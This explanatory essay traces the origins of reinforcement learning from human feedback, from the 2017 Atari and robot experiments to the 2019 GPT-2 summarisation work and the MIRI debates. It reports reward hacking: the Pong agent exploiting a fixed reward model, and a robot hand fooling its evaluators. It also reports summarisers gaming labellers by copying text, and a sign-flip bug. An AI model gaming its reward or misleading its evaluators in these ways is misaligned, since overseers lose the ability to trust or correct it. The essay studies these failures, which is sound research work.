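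The blogger Jeff Kaufman summarised Amodei's own reasons for working on the problem in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). An intelligent system has to predict what will happen, act on its predictions and pursue complex goals. Researchers had been able to put most of their effort into prediction and action because the goal is easy to state in tasks like Go or handwriting recognition. Amodei feared that when AGI arrived, people might not have had enough practice at specifying complicated goals to get it right. He also wanted safety research to be useful as ordinary machine learning, so that experiments would show researchers whether they were making progress.

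Amodei gave a reason for doing this in games when Wiblin (2017) interviewed him for *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. OpenAI's safety team then consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to join a few weeks later. He thought a wrong objective could cause the same kind of trouble in an AGI as in a very simple agent playing a video game. His argument is convincing for a badly chosen score, since the boat agent didn't need much intelligence to exploit one. It is weaker for failures that require a system to understand the people judging it, because an agent trained to play Atari has no model of people.

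### The method, step by step

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried the idea on simulated robots and Atari games. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Their method trains the policy and the reward model together, through three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
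2. The software takes two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a labeller. The labeller can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
3. Training adjusts the reward model so that it fits the labellers' choices so far.

The policy then trains against the improved reward model and behaves differently, which produces new clips for the labeller to compare. At the start the policy moves at random, so the labeller chooses between two poor attempts. The labeller compares clips less often as training goes on.

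To save the judges' time, the researchers trained three copies of the reward model on different samples of their answers and asked about the pairs on which the copies disagreed most. This method was crude, and on some tasks the agent would have done better with pairs picked at random.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. Call the sum of these numbers R. For two clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

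P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)),

where e is about 2.718. Suppose clip A has a total of 3 and clip B a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the probability is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings giving an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

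As with a language model's loss, the penalty for a prediction is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Reducing the total penalty over thousands of comparisons moves the rewards towards values that fit the labellers' choices. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded every "can't tell". Labellers never say which moment of a clip they liked, but similar moments appear in many clips, so the reward model can gradually learn which ones affect the choices.

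People sometimes make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious, so the researchers assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 73% to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71%. More importantly, it keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, which limits the penalty for one wrong key press to about 3. Without this limit, a few mistakes could distort the rewards badly.

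The researchers asked for comparisons because they found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. Comparisons also meant that people didn't have to revise a scoring scale as the agent improved, a benefit Christiano had pointed out in *Efficient feedback*. On the robot tasks, training the reward model to predict comparisons worked much better than training it to predict scores. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

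### What the agents learned

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a score, which the researchers hid from the agent. They blacked out the part of the Atari screen that displays it. They also removed the rule that ends an attempt when a robot falls over, because an agent could have learned from it that falling was bad. Because the tasks had a true score, the researchers could compare agents trained on human judgements with agents trained by ordinary RL on that score, and with agents trained on the choices of a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher score.

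| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to ordinary RL on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed: better than ordinary RL on one game, well short on others |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | about 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | Stayed level much of the time; changes of background confused it |

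On the robot tasks, human comparisons were between half as useful and fully as useful as the same number of simulated ones. Human feedback worked better than simulated feedback on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped it learn to move. The goals were simple, however. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues noted that the true scores were linear or quadratic functions of distances, positions and velocities, and mostly linear. An author supplied the comparisons for two of the eight tasks. Each curve for human feedback came from a single run, while the others were averages of five, so small differences between the human curves and the others mean little.

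Atari games were harder. With 3,300 comparisons from the simulated judge, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they came close to RL's performance but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they never matched it. Agents trained on human feedback usually did as well as those trained with the simulated judge or slightly worse, and often did about as well as when the simulated judge gave 40% fewer comparisons. The researchers suspected that the shortfall came from labellers' mistakes, inconsistency between labellers, and irregular working hours, which meant too many comparisons came from the same stage of training.

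The worst result with human feedback was on Qbert, in which a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. The agent never learned to get past the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds from this game are confusing. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) said that the method did not work at all on a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave agents expert demonstrations as well as comparisons, and tested them on nine games.

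Human feedback did better than ordinary RL on Enduro, a racing game in which the aim is to overtake other cars. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so it learns very little from the true score. Labellers tended to prefer clips in which the car made progress towards overtaking, which let the agent start learning long before it passed its first car.

The backflip best illustrated the method's purpose, because the robot's simulator had no score for backflips. Training it took less than an hour of a person's time, during which the policy collected about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers also wrote a reward function by hand, which took them two hours. It rewarded backward rotation, with extra terms for height and for the robot's movements, and produced a much less elegant backflip. For all three new behaviours in the table, the researchers, who knew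 the system well, made the comparisons themselves, and the only way to assess the result was to watch it.

The reviewers for NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference that published the paper, were divided. One called it an interesting approach to an important problem and expected it to attract a lot of attention. Another described it as a trivial extension of earlier methods, and a third as rather incremental. The two critics had a point about the algorithm, since Riad Akrour and colleagues had trained agents on human preferences years before, on much simpler tasks and with hand-designed features. But Christiano wanted to learn whether the approach was practical with deep RL, which the earlier experiments could not show.

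The third reviewer also found the explanation of one strange result unsatisfying and wanted a more rigorous analysis. With 1,400 comparisons from the simulated judge, agents on the robot tasks did slightly better than agents trained on the true score, even though the judge's comparisons were based only on that score. Christiano and colleagues thought the reward model might assign reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a high score, which would make learning easier. The conference version mentions two other possible causes, the scale of the rewards and a setting that encourages exploration, without deciding between them. The advantage over ordinary RL remains poorly explained, but the researchers were only trying to do nearly as well.

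### Two ways to fool the reward

In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and then trained the policy against a reward model that no longer changed. In Pong, where each player tries to hit the ball past the other's paddle, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any. It hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern for as long as the game allowed.

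Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking. As the policy improved, it reached situations that no labeller had compared, and the reward model had to extrapolate. Where the model overestimated the reward, RL trained the agent to seek out those situations. Any labeller who saw the endless rally could have corrected the error, so the method collects new comparisons throughout training.

OpenAI described a different failure in a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators saw a flat picture and could not judge the distance between hand and object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

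More comparisons would have corrected the Pong agent's behaviour but made the hand's worse, because the reward model was correctly predicting the choices of evaluators who were wrong. The researchers could detect this error because they knew what a grasp was and had other ways of finding out where the hand was, but nothing in the method could. RL strengthens whatever behaviour gets approval, so the hand could mislead the evaluators without having any idea of deceiving them. Christiano had expected people's evaluations to fail at some point, and this was a small, early example that he could study.

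### What the games showed about cost and about values

The experiments largely answered the objection about cost, at least for tasks that are easy to judge. Labellers took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours. Christiano and colleagues calculated that this labour would cost about $36 at minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. The 5,500 pairs of clips for one game contain about five hours of footage, or roughly 0.6% of the 930 hours the agent played. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would have diminishing returns, because labour was already about as cheap as computing.

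Leike and colleagues were more cautious, writing that hundreds or thousands of comparisons per task were still too many for real-world problems. The low price also depended on people deciding quickly, because the method reduced the number of judgements but not the time a difficult one took. At ten minutes each, 5,500 judgements by a specialist paid $50 an hour would cost about $46,000.

The games showed much less about human values. The contractors who made most of the comparisons didn't have to decide what they wanted, because the researchers told them what to prefer. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, they were to choose the clip in which its centre moved further to the right or, if the clips were about equal, the one in which it was higher. For the Atari games, they played for five minutes and then followed a short list of good and bad events. These experiments tested whether people could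 pass on a goal that someone had already written down in a sentence or two.

The instructions also told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and, in Atari, to ignore how the agent had reached that situation. This made the work fast and consistent. But Christiano's strategy required people to evaluate actions by their expected consequences, and few consequences that people care about appear within two seconds.

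The experiments also didn't have to deal with people who want different things. The formula assumes that a single set of rewards explains everyone's choices, and it treats disagreement as error. If half the labellers strongly prefer clip A and the other half strongly prefer clip B, the rewards that best fit their answers are equal, just as they would be if everyone had thought the clips equally good. This hardly matters in Pong, because everyone can see which side missed the ball. But if the labellers were comparing two answers to a question about abortion, the reward model would lose the most important fact about their opinions, which is that they strongly disagree.

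## The case for moving from games to language

After human feedback worked in games, Christiano planned to repeat the experiment with a language model. He thought language was the most important domain for studying the method, and Irving was even more convinced of this. Experiments with games and robots were easier to run and score, but the group had several reasons to move to language, some stronger than others.

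### Why language

Games involve hardly any of the values people care about. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and his colleague Amanda Askell complained that safety research often stopped at video games, robotics and small artificial grid worlds. They warned that some problems on the human side might appear only in more realistic settings, such as a conversation about a question of values. Prejudice, for example, may affect how people judge job applications but not how they judge a game of Pong. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of identical CVs, one under a white-sounding name and one under a black-sounding name. Employers called back the applicants with white-sounding names significantly more often. An AI system trained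 on those employers' choices would probably learn the same bias, which researchers could not study using Atari games.

Moving from games to language would make it harder to tell whether the method had worked, because nothing like an Atari game's true score exists for the quality of a summary or the honesty of an answer.

The second reason was that people say what they want in words. On Filan's podcast AXRP (episode 16, 2022), Irving said that if we want AI to do what people want, we should ask them. A person choosing between two clips can show which movement they like, but can't easily explain that a promise matters more to them than money. Language also allows better questions. Irving and Askell thought people might answer more accurately if asked which option they prefer in light of a particular argument, rather than just "Do you prefer A or B?" For example, someone comparing CVs could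 first hear that names tend to influence recruiters.

Irving also argued that working on language would save effort. He thought designers would need language to align any AI system, whatever its job, so they would always be working on language plus some other domain. If the other domain is also language, they have less to build. This works only if the lessons carry over to other domains, and someone who builds surgical robots would still have to study fine movements separately. Researchers who planned to align AI through written reasoning also assumed, often without stating it, that language could supply all the high-level thinking a competitive system needs.

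The group's more ambitious plans, amplification and debate, also required language because both need AI systems that can explain themselves to people. Irving told AXRP that he, Christiano and Amodei had first explored such schemes through thought experiments and small mathematical models, and had reached the point where they needed to try them in real language. A model might base an answer on millions of documents, but a person has time to check only a few paragraphs, so the model has to pick out the part of its reasoning that matters most to the person's decision.

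A system that can explain itself can also mislead people. Irving and Askell expected advanced systems to give plausible answers with errors that were hard to notice. A system could do this without intending to deceive, because training on human ratings might give it no standard of truth other than which answers people rate highly. This danger is a good reason to test human feedback in language, where people are much easier to mislead than they are about a game of Pong.

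The last reason was that training on text would teach a model much of what people take for granted before anyone gave it feedback. In a recorded conversation between Anthropic's co-founders, one recalled an idea from their time at OpenAI that AI might become very powerful without understanding human values or even being able to communicate with people.

This knowledge matters because values are intertwined with facts. For example, a rule that mentions gender is of little use to a system that can't recognise gender reliably. Irving and Askell cited a test in which commercial gender classifiers misclassified 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. They suggested that AI systems could learn about the world from cheap sources such as books and the internet. Researchers could then save slow and expensive human judgements for separating good patterns from bad ones. Those judgements would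 still be essential, because a model can know what people value without acting on it.

### The sentiment neuron and the failed prototype

Radford had already found evidence that a model can learn about human attitudes just by predicting text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a neural network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. The network was an LSTM, an older kind that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it in a fixed set of numbers, in this case 4,096. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

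The researchers then used those numbers in a simple classifier to decide whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. It was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed only 232 labelled examples to match that earlier system, which had used 6,920. With 11 examples, it matched a weaker system.

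One of the 4,096 numbers seemed to hold nearly all the information about whether a review was favourable. On a different set of film reviews, a cut-off on this number alone classified 92.3% correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 together. The researchers could also make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing the number's value as it wrote, though the unfavourable ones sometimes contained praise as well.

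*Interpretability and Feature Representations*, a later analysis, found that removing the single "sentiment neuron" made little difference to a classifier, and that 100 randomly chosen neurons outperformed it. The network evidently held information about sentiment in many places. This hardly affects the case for language models, because the important result was that the network contained this information and a few labels were enough to extract it.

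The finding's narrow range was a bigger limitation. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the network did slightly worse than a simple classifier based on common words and phrases, and extra labels hardly helped. Radford and colleagues pointed out that product reviews don't discuss hospitality or atmosphere. The network also did poorly at rating how closely two descriptions of pictures or videos were related in meaning. And whether someone likes a product is a very small part of human values.

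In the summer of 2017, Christiano and Radford tried training an LSTM language model with human feedback. Irving told 80,000 Hours that it hadn't worked. Christiano recalled that the prototype, which they built before transformers were available, didn't look promising enough to scale up.

Amodei later said that the models of the time weren't smart enough for RLHF, and that this was "the whole reason" for making them larger. "The whole reason" is probably an overstatement. In the same conversation, another Anthropic co-founder said the safety team also worked on scaling to forecast AI trends, which would help people take safety seriously. OpenAI had also suggested in April 2017 that larger models might represent text better, without mentioning human feedback. Still, a better language model was clearly useful to the group. In 2019 Amodei told a journalist that he wanted one strong enough to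 have a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences.

Irving wanted to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate. The larger team he started in 2018 had to build much of its own software for training and running language models, because colleagues were still developing GPT-2. Christiano had hoped to finish the language version of the games experiment in the first half of 2018 and have a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He later called both estimates about 2.5 times too optimistic. The first results came out in September 2019.

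### How the 2019 experiments worked

Ziegler and colleagues gave a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 four tasks. In two of them, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a style that was either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. The other two were to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from Reddit. Irving told AXRP that the team chose summaries because the task seemed self-contained, since a labeller would need to look only at the article and the summary.

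The training adapted the method from the games:

1. GPT-2 wrote four outputs for the same input, and a labeller picked the best. Reading the input takes time, so the researchers got more from each reading by offering four options instead of two.
2. Training fitted a reward model to these choices, using the formula from the games extended to four options. The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer, so it already had some grasp of English.
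3. RL trained another copy of GPT-2, the policy, against the reward model. The policy made two million attempts.
4. In some runs, labellers kept supplying fresh comparisons during training, as they had in the games.

An earlier version asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10 but, as in the games, people found it hard to rate consistently. If most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

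The main addition to the method was a way to stop the policy from drifting towards unfamiliar text that the reward model might badly overrate. In a test with an automatic score for positive sentiment, the policy produced nonsense such as "easily easily easily!" when trained without any restraint.

They therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. If x is the input and y is the output, the policy trains on

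R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original language model would have written it. β sets the strength of the penalty, and the logarithm is natural.

The researchers set β to 0.1 for news summaries. Suppose the reward model gives a sensible output a score of 2, and the policy is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write it. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the penalty is 0.69 and the final reward is 1.31. Now suppose a string of nonsense scores 3, but the policy is 10^15 times as likely as the original model to write it. The penalty is about 3.45, so the final reward is −0.45, which is lower than the sensible output's reward despite the higher score.

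The penalty is named after the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm over all the policy's outputs. The divergence is zero when the policy is identical to the original model and positive otherwise.

If the score r is fixed and training works perfectly, the final policy gives each output a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

With β = 0.1, one extra point of score makes an output about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely relative to the alternatives. This leaves the policy a lot of room to change, but an output that the original model would almost never have written still needs a very high score to become likely.

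The penalty also kept the policy's writing varied. In the style tasks, it was part of the task's definition, because labellers judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Style took 5,000 comparisons

On the style tasks, labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original GPT-2 for 88% of passages on sentiment and 86% on description. The researchers tested each task on 1,024 passages, with three labellers voting on each passage. In one passage, three people approach the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The original model continued with one of them introducing herself and her friend. In one of the new model's continuations, the constable stood up and smiled, clearly glad to see them.

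More data hardly helped. Models trained on 20,000 comparisons beat those trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time for sentiment and 53% for description. The researchers had used about as many comparisons as in the smaller set, 5,500, for a single Atari game, although each language comparison gave more information because people chose the best of four options instead of two. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that the style tasks may have needed so little data because, as Radford had found, a model trained on text can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labels.

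Human feedback also worked better than an automatic substitute. The researchers trained another policy on a classifier's scores, after the classifier had learned to recognise favourable Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77% of passages. The classifier measured sentiment in product reviews reasonably well, but it was a poor guide to what people meant by a happy continuation of a story.

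The percentages have a weakness, which the researchers called "perilous": the labellers who judged the final models came from the same workforce as those who had trained them. A high score shows that training matched the labellers' choices, but those choices may not capture what the researchers cared about. This made little visible difference on the style tasks but mattered a great deal on the summaries.

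### Summaries became copies

The main summarization models used 60,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred these models' summaries to the original GPT-2's on 91% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts, and to summaries written by people on 84% of the articles and 96% of the posts.

The summaries were not as good as this result suggests. Labellers preferred a copy of the text's first three sentences to the trained model's summary for 60% of news articles and 55% of Reddit posts. The model had learned to do something similar, as OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) showed by counting how many sentences in each summary were new. The researchers also checked 30 summaries from each model on each task to see whether the source supported every statement.

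| Source of the summaries | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.7% | 98.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Original GPT-2 | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| GPT-2 trained on people's summaries | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19/30 | 8/30 |
| GPT-2 trained on comparisons | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29/30 | 26/30 |
| GPT-2 trained on both | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20/30 | 11/30 |

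The model trained on comparisons was by far the most accurate, mainly because it copied sentences from the article, and a copied sentence usually remains true. The models that put things in their own words often swapped names or combined several sentences into a false one. Training on comparisons made the summaries accurate without making GPT-2 much better at paraphrasing correctly. The model trained on both kinds of data still wrote mostly new sentences, and 19 of its 30 Reddit summaries contained something the post did not support.

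The copying was at least selective. The model began its summary with a news article's first three words 77.6% of the time overall, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". But the original GPT-2 also tended to skip such openings, so the researchers could not tell whether the reward model had learned anything more than to reward copying.

### Why the labellers rewarded copying

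The labellers' instructions partly explain why RL made GPT-2 copy more often. Labellers were to mark down summaries containing information missing from the source, but they had no instructions about copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and its copies were accurate, so labellers chose them and RL reinforced the copying.

This doesn't explain why labellers preferred copies to summaries written by people. The researchers checked the human summaries and found them accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They concluded that labellers, who want to work quickly, were probably taking the shortcut of picking summaries that copied the text. Checking for a copied sentence is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is fair.

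The policy had learned to satisfy its judges, like the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, and more feedback of the same kind would have reinforced the copying. But the researchers could check the hand's actual position, whereas a summary's quality is partly a matter of opinion. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when choosing among four options, compared with 25% for random choices.

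The labellers agreed less often. In the main text of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues reported that authors and labellers agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. Their appendix gives those figures for agreement between labellers, and puts agreement between authors and labellers at 44% on sentiment and 38% on summaries. The appendix is probably right, since it sets out all the comparisons with their margins of error. If so, labellers agreed with each other on Reddit summaries more than they agreed with the authors, as one would expect if many of them shared a shortcut. But the margins are wide, and on sentiment the labellers agreed with the authors more than with each other.

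Scale AI, the company that supplied the labellers, screened for careless work. A few trusted labellers learned each task from the researchers' instructions, and the company collected examples on which they agreed. It then mixed these examples into the other labellers' work and removed people who did badly on them. This can catch someone who clicks at random, but it would miss a shortcut that the trusted labellers also used.

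The need for fresh data made the problem worse. In the offline version of the experiment, labellers compared only outputs from the original GPT-2, and the reward model then stayed fixed. In the online version, they kept comparing outputs from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times after training began. The two versions did equally well on the style tasks, but on summaries labellers preferred the online model about 65% of the time. The offline Reddit model often wrote inaccurate summaries.

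The likely reason is that the summarising policy moved further from the writing its reward model had learned from, the same problem that had caused the endless rallies in Pong. The size of the benefit is uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs, and on Reddit posts the model trained on 60,000 comparisons lost to one trained on 30,000 about 60% of the time.

Fresh data had to arrive quickly, however. Scale AI typically took about 30 minutes to return a comparison. By the time the company identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's choices. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished. They decided to collect future comparisons in large batches and train on each batch before collecting the next. The reward model would still train on the policy's newer writing, but the researchers would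 have time to check the labels.

### The night the reward changed sign

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The policy now trained to get the lowest score it could. A mistake like this would usually produce gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and with the two changes together the penalty still kept the policy close to natural language. In effect, the policy was trying to maximise

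−r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

This happened on the sentiment task, where the researchers had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. Explicit text therefore got the lowest scores, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

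OpenAI suggested that an Andon cord, which any worker on Toyota's production lines can pull to stop the line, could have prevented this. The labellers could judge the outputs but had no way to stop the training.

The incident also shows a limit of the argument that language models are safer because they absorb human knowledge. The better a reward model predicts what people find offensive, the better it can guide a policy towards producing it. The KL penalty, which the researchers had added to keep the writing sensible, made the bad output more fluent. The incident was the result of an ordinary programming mistake and not a sign that the policy had goals of its own, but the mistake made a working alignment method produce what people least wanted.

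### How far the experiments tested the bet

The style results were a clear advance on the failed 2017 prototype. They fit Amodei's view that the earlier models had been too weak, though the researchers did not test this directly. By 2019 they had a larger model, a transformer instead of an LSTM, and much better software, and any of these could explain the improvement.

The summaries supported the move to language more strongly, even though they were less successful. Irving and Askell had predicted in February 2019 that some human problems would appear only in realistic tasks. Seven months later, the team reported such a problem in summarising the news. The Atari labellers had clear instructions about good and bad events and needed only a few seconds for each choice, whereas the people comparing summaries had to weigh accuracy against coverage, repetition and grammar.

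The experiments provided much less evidence about human values. Writing cheerful or vividly descriptive text has little to do with morality. OpenAI argued that language allows training to include important criteria such as "don't lie", but accuracy was the only such criterion the experiments tested, through summarization. The policy met it mostly by copying sentences from the source text instead of rephrasing them.

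The experiments also did not test whether AI could help people judge its work. The policy never explained or defended a summary, and labellers could only pick the best of four options. The researchers thought it might be better to ask labellers to describe a summary's problems or suggest a correction. Two people who disagree about which of two flaws is worse may still agree that both are real.

Summarising was also less self-contained than the team had thought. Irving told AXRP that the best summary of an article often uses knowledge from outside it, for example to explain jargon. In one dataset, many human summaries converted sums of money into another currency, using an exchange rate the writer must have looked up. A labeller who sees only the article can't tell whether such a figure is right, and labellers in the 2019 experiments had instructions to penalise it.

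OpenAI kept the basic method and the KL penalty for its next summarization project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. By the time it published *Our approach to alignment research*, RLHF was its main technique for aligning the language models it released.

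## The routes set aside and the case for them

When OpenAI's safety researchers chose human feedback, they left several alternatives to others. They argued against understanding intelligence before building it, defining values formally, working out values from behaviour, and waiting. They never showed that simulated worlds or plain imitation would fail, and OpenAI continued to use both.

### Understanding intelligence before building it

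The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagreed most deeply with Christiano. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, mathematical research on what goals, reasoning and agency are. MIRI wanted to understand these before anyone built powerful AI.

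One question was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Another was how an agent could trust a more capable successor it had designed. This is hard because a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore can't simply approve a successor that reasons by the same rules.

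Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, put its argument bluntly in the comments on its fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025). He wrote that any system able to end all wars or take people to the stars would be very hard to make safe, because building one that doesn't care about people is far easier than building one that does. MIRI had expected this to be hard even for a machine made of parts its designers thoroughly understood. In his view, deep learning makes it harder because engineers grow these systems instead of crafting them.

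A critic in the same discussion quoted the writer Clara Collier's complaint that Yudkowsky had been highly sceptical of neural networks for years, yet MIRI's story stayed the same after they succeeded. Sabien replied that MIRI's view had never depended on the technology. Another commenter accepted that powerful AI would be hard to make safe, but thought MIRI's stronger claim, that it would very probably kill everyone, had to rest on details of how real systems work. This is a fair demand, because an argument that applies equally to every possible design is hard to test on any of them.

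Christiano had answered the pessimists in his 2016 essay by arguing that to show nobody can align prosaic AGI, someone would have to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Security engineers face the same problem when they claim that nobody can break into a system. He thought MIRI's arguments fell far short of the rigour such a proof needs.

He also argued that a pessimist should want people to work on the problem. If prosaic AGI can't be aligned, researchers won't be able to catch up after someone builds it, and people will have to prevent a catastrophe by agreeing not to build it. AI researchers would probably need strong evidence that alignment is impossible before they seriously considered another approach, and a determined attempt at alignment might provide it.

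This argument shows that MIRI's pessimism was unproven, not that it was wrong. It also assumes that failure would be easy to recognise, but a failing research programme can look much like one that needs another five years, especially to the people running it.

MIRI's route also needed time. In 2018, Christiano told 80,000 Hours (*Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*) that competition was in some sense the only reason there was a problem, because nobody can go slowly while others go fast. He guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large, since most people would still want nicer things next year. A group that refused to use large-scale machine learning until it understood intelligence would probably finish long after its competitors.

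### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

In 2018 Yudkowsky set out his objections to amplification, Christiano's plan for combining many weak but trusted agents into an overseer for a stronger one. Christiano answered the objections one at a time.

Yudkowsky began with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who speaks no Chinese follows written rules that let the whole system converse in Chinese. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the person inside doesn't understand the conversation, they also can't use it to order the food they like. In the same way, decent people who each carry out one small step of a vast calculation can't stop it from doing harm that none of them can see, so aligned parts don't automatically make an aligned whole.

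Christiano agreed, and said his plan had never relied on this. He thought misaligned aims came from particular optimisation pressures. He hoped to build weak agents without those pressures, combine them in a way that added none, and repeat the process. He conceded that if the combination began optimising for something harmful, they would be "back to square one".

Yudkowsky then asked for a demonstration that small steps could add up to real understanding. He asked how a succession of agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each started out knowing only arithmetic and worked for a single day, long enough to learn some algebra. This method trains neural networks using information about how slopes change, without writing out the enormous table of numbers that would normally hold it. He chose it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it to someone who didn't understand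 calculus. He suspected that the agents could invent it only by running a program that none of them understood, in which case their good intentions would not affect what the program did.

Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can break hard thinking into easy pieces. He wanted to find simple tasks on which they expected different results, then run the experiment. He couldn't use Yudkowsky's example, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

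Another objection concerned unwanted side effects. Suppose someone trains an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run the program and see that it works. It is much harder to check that the program doesn't also do something else, such as switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. A careful team would have to solve new problems that a team concerned only with getting X could skip, and he thought difficulties of this kind could easily add two years to a project.

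Christiano planned to deal with this in two steps. A smarter overseer with some view of the AI's internal workings would detect when an action had been chosen partly for its side effects, and other techniques would search for situations in which the AI was likely to behave badly. He considered both steps hard, and wrote that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his own approach was doomed.

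They also agreed that a large increase in computation would be a problem. In an earlier conversation, Christiano had mentioned training a million different predictors and comparing them to catch the dishonest ones. Yudkowsky objected that this would take a million times as much computation. Christiano replied that he had offered it only as one possibility and had since become pessimistic about it. He thought even a tenfold slowdown would be almost fatal, because less careful developers would build their systems first.

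Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could produce an aligned powerful AGI only if someone already had an aligned superintelligence. He still found Christiano's ideas exciting and recommended giving him as much money as he could use. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real, but not that they favoured MIRI's approach. He thought decision theory and the other topics in agent foundations would leave the same problems in place, so working on those topics looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He thought they would help most if people gave up large-scale machine learning. He wasn't sure whether he would rather have to do that and still beat Google to AGI, or settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

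A defender of MIRI replied that its researchers did not want to abandon machine learning. They expected an aligned AGI, if anyone built one, to combine ordinary machine learning with parts that looked quite different. The two sides disagreed about whether the methods of 2018 were enough to solve the central problems. With no proof on either side, OpenAI's group rejected agent foundations because it judged other work more promising.

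Yudkowsky once doubted that a fairly weak AI could tell which consequences of a plan people care about. For example, an AI planning to rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house might not know to mention that her music collection would be destroyed. After GPT-3 appeared, Christiano wrote that it already understood people well enough to do this, and that Yudkowsky had been too confident in his pessimism.

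MIRI's Nate Soares agreed that AI systems would learn what people want fairly well without much trouble. He read the grandmother example as a point about how hard it is to specify what you want. He did not expect good behaviour in a weak system to reveal much about a dangerous one, just as apes having children did not mean their human descendants would try to have as many as possible.

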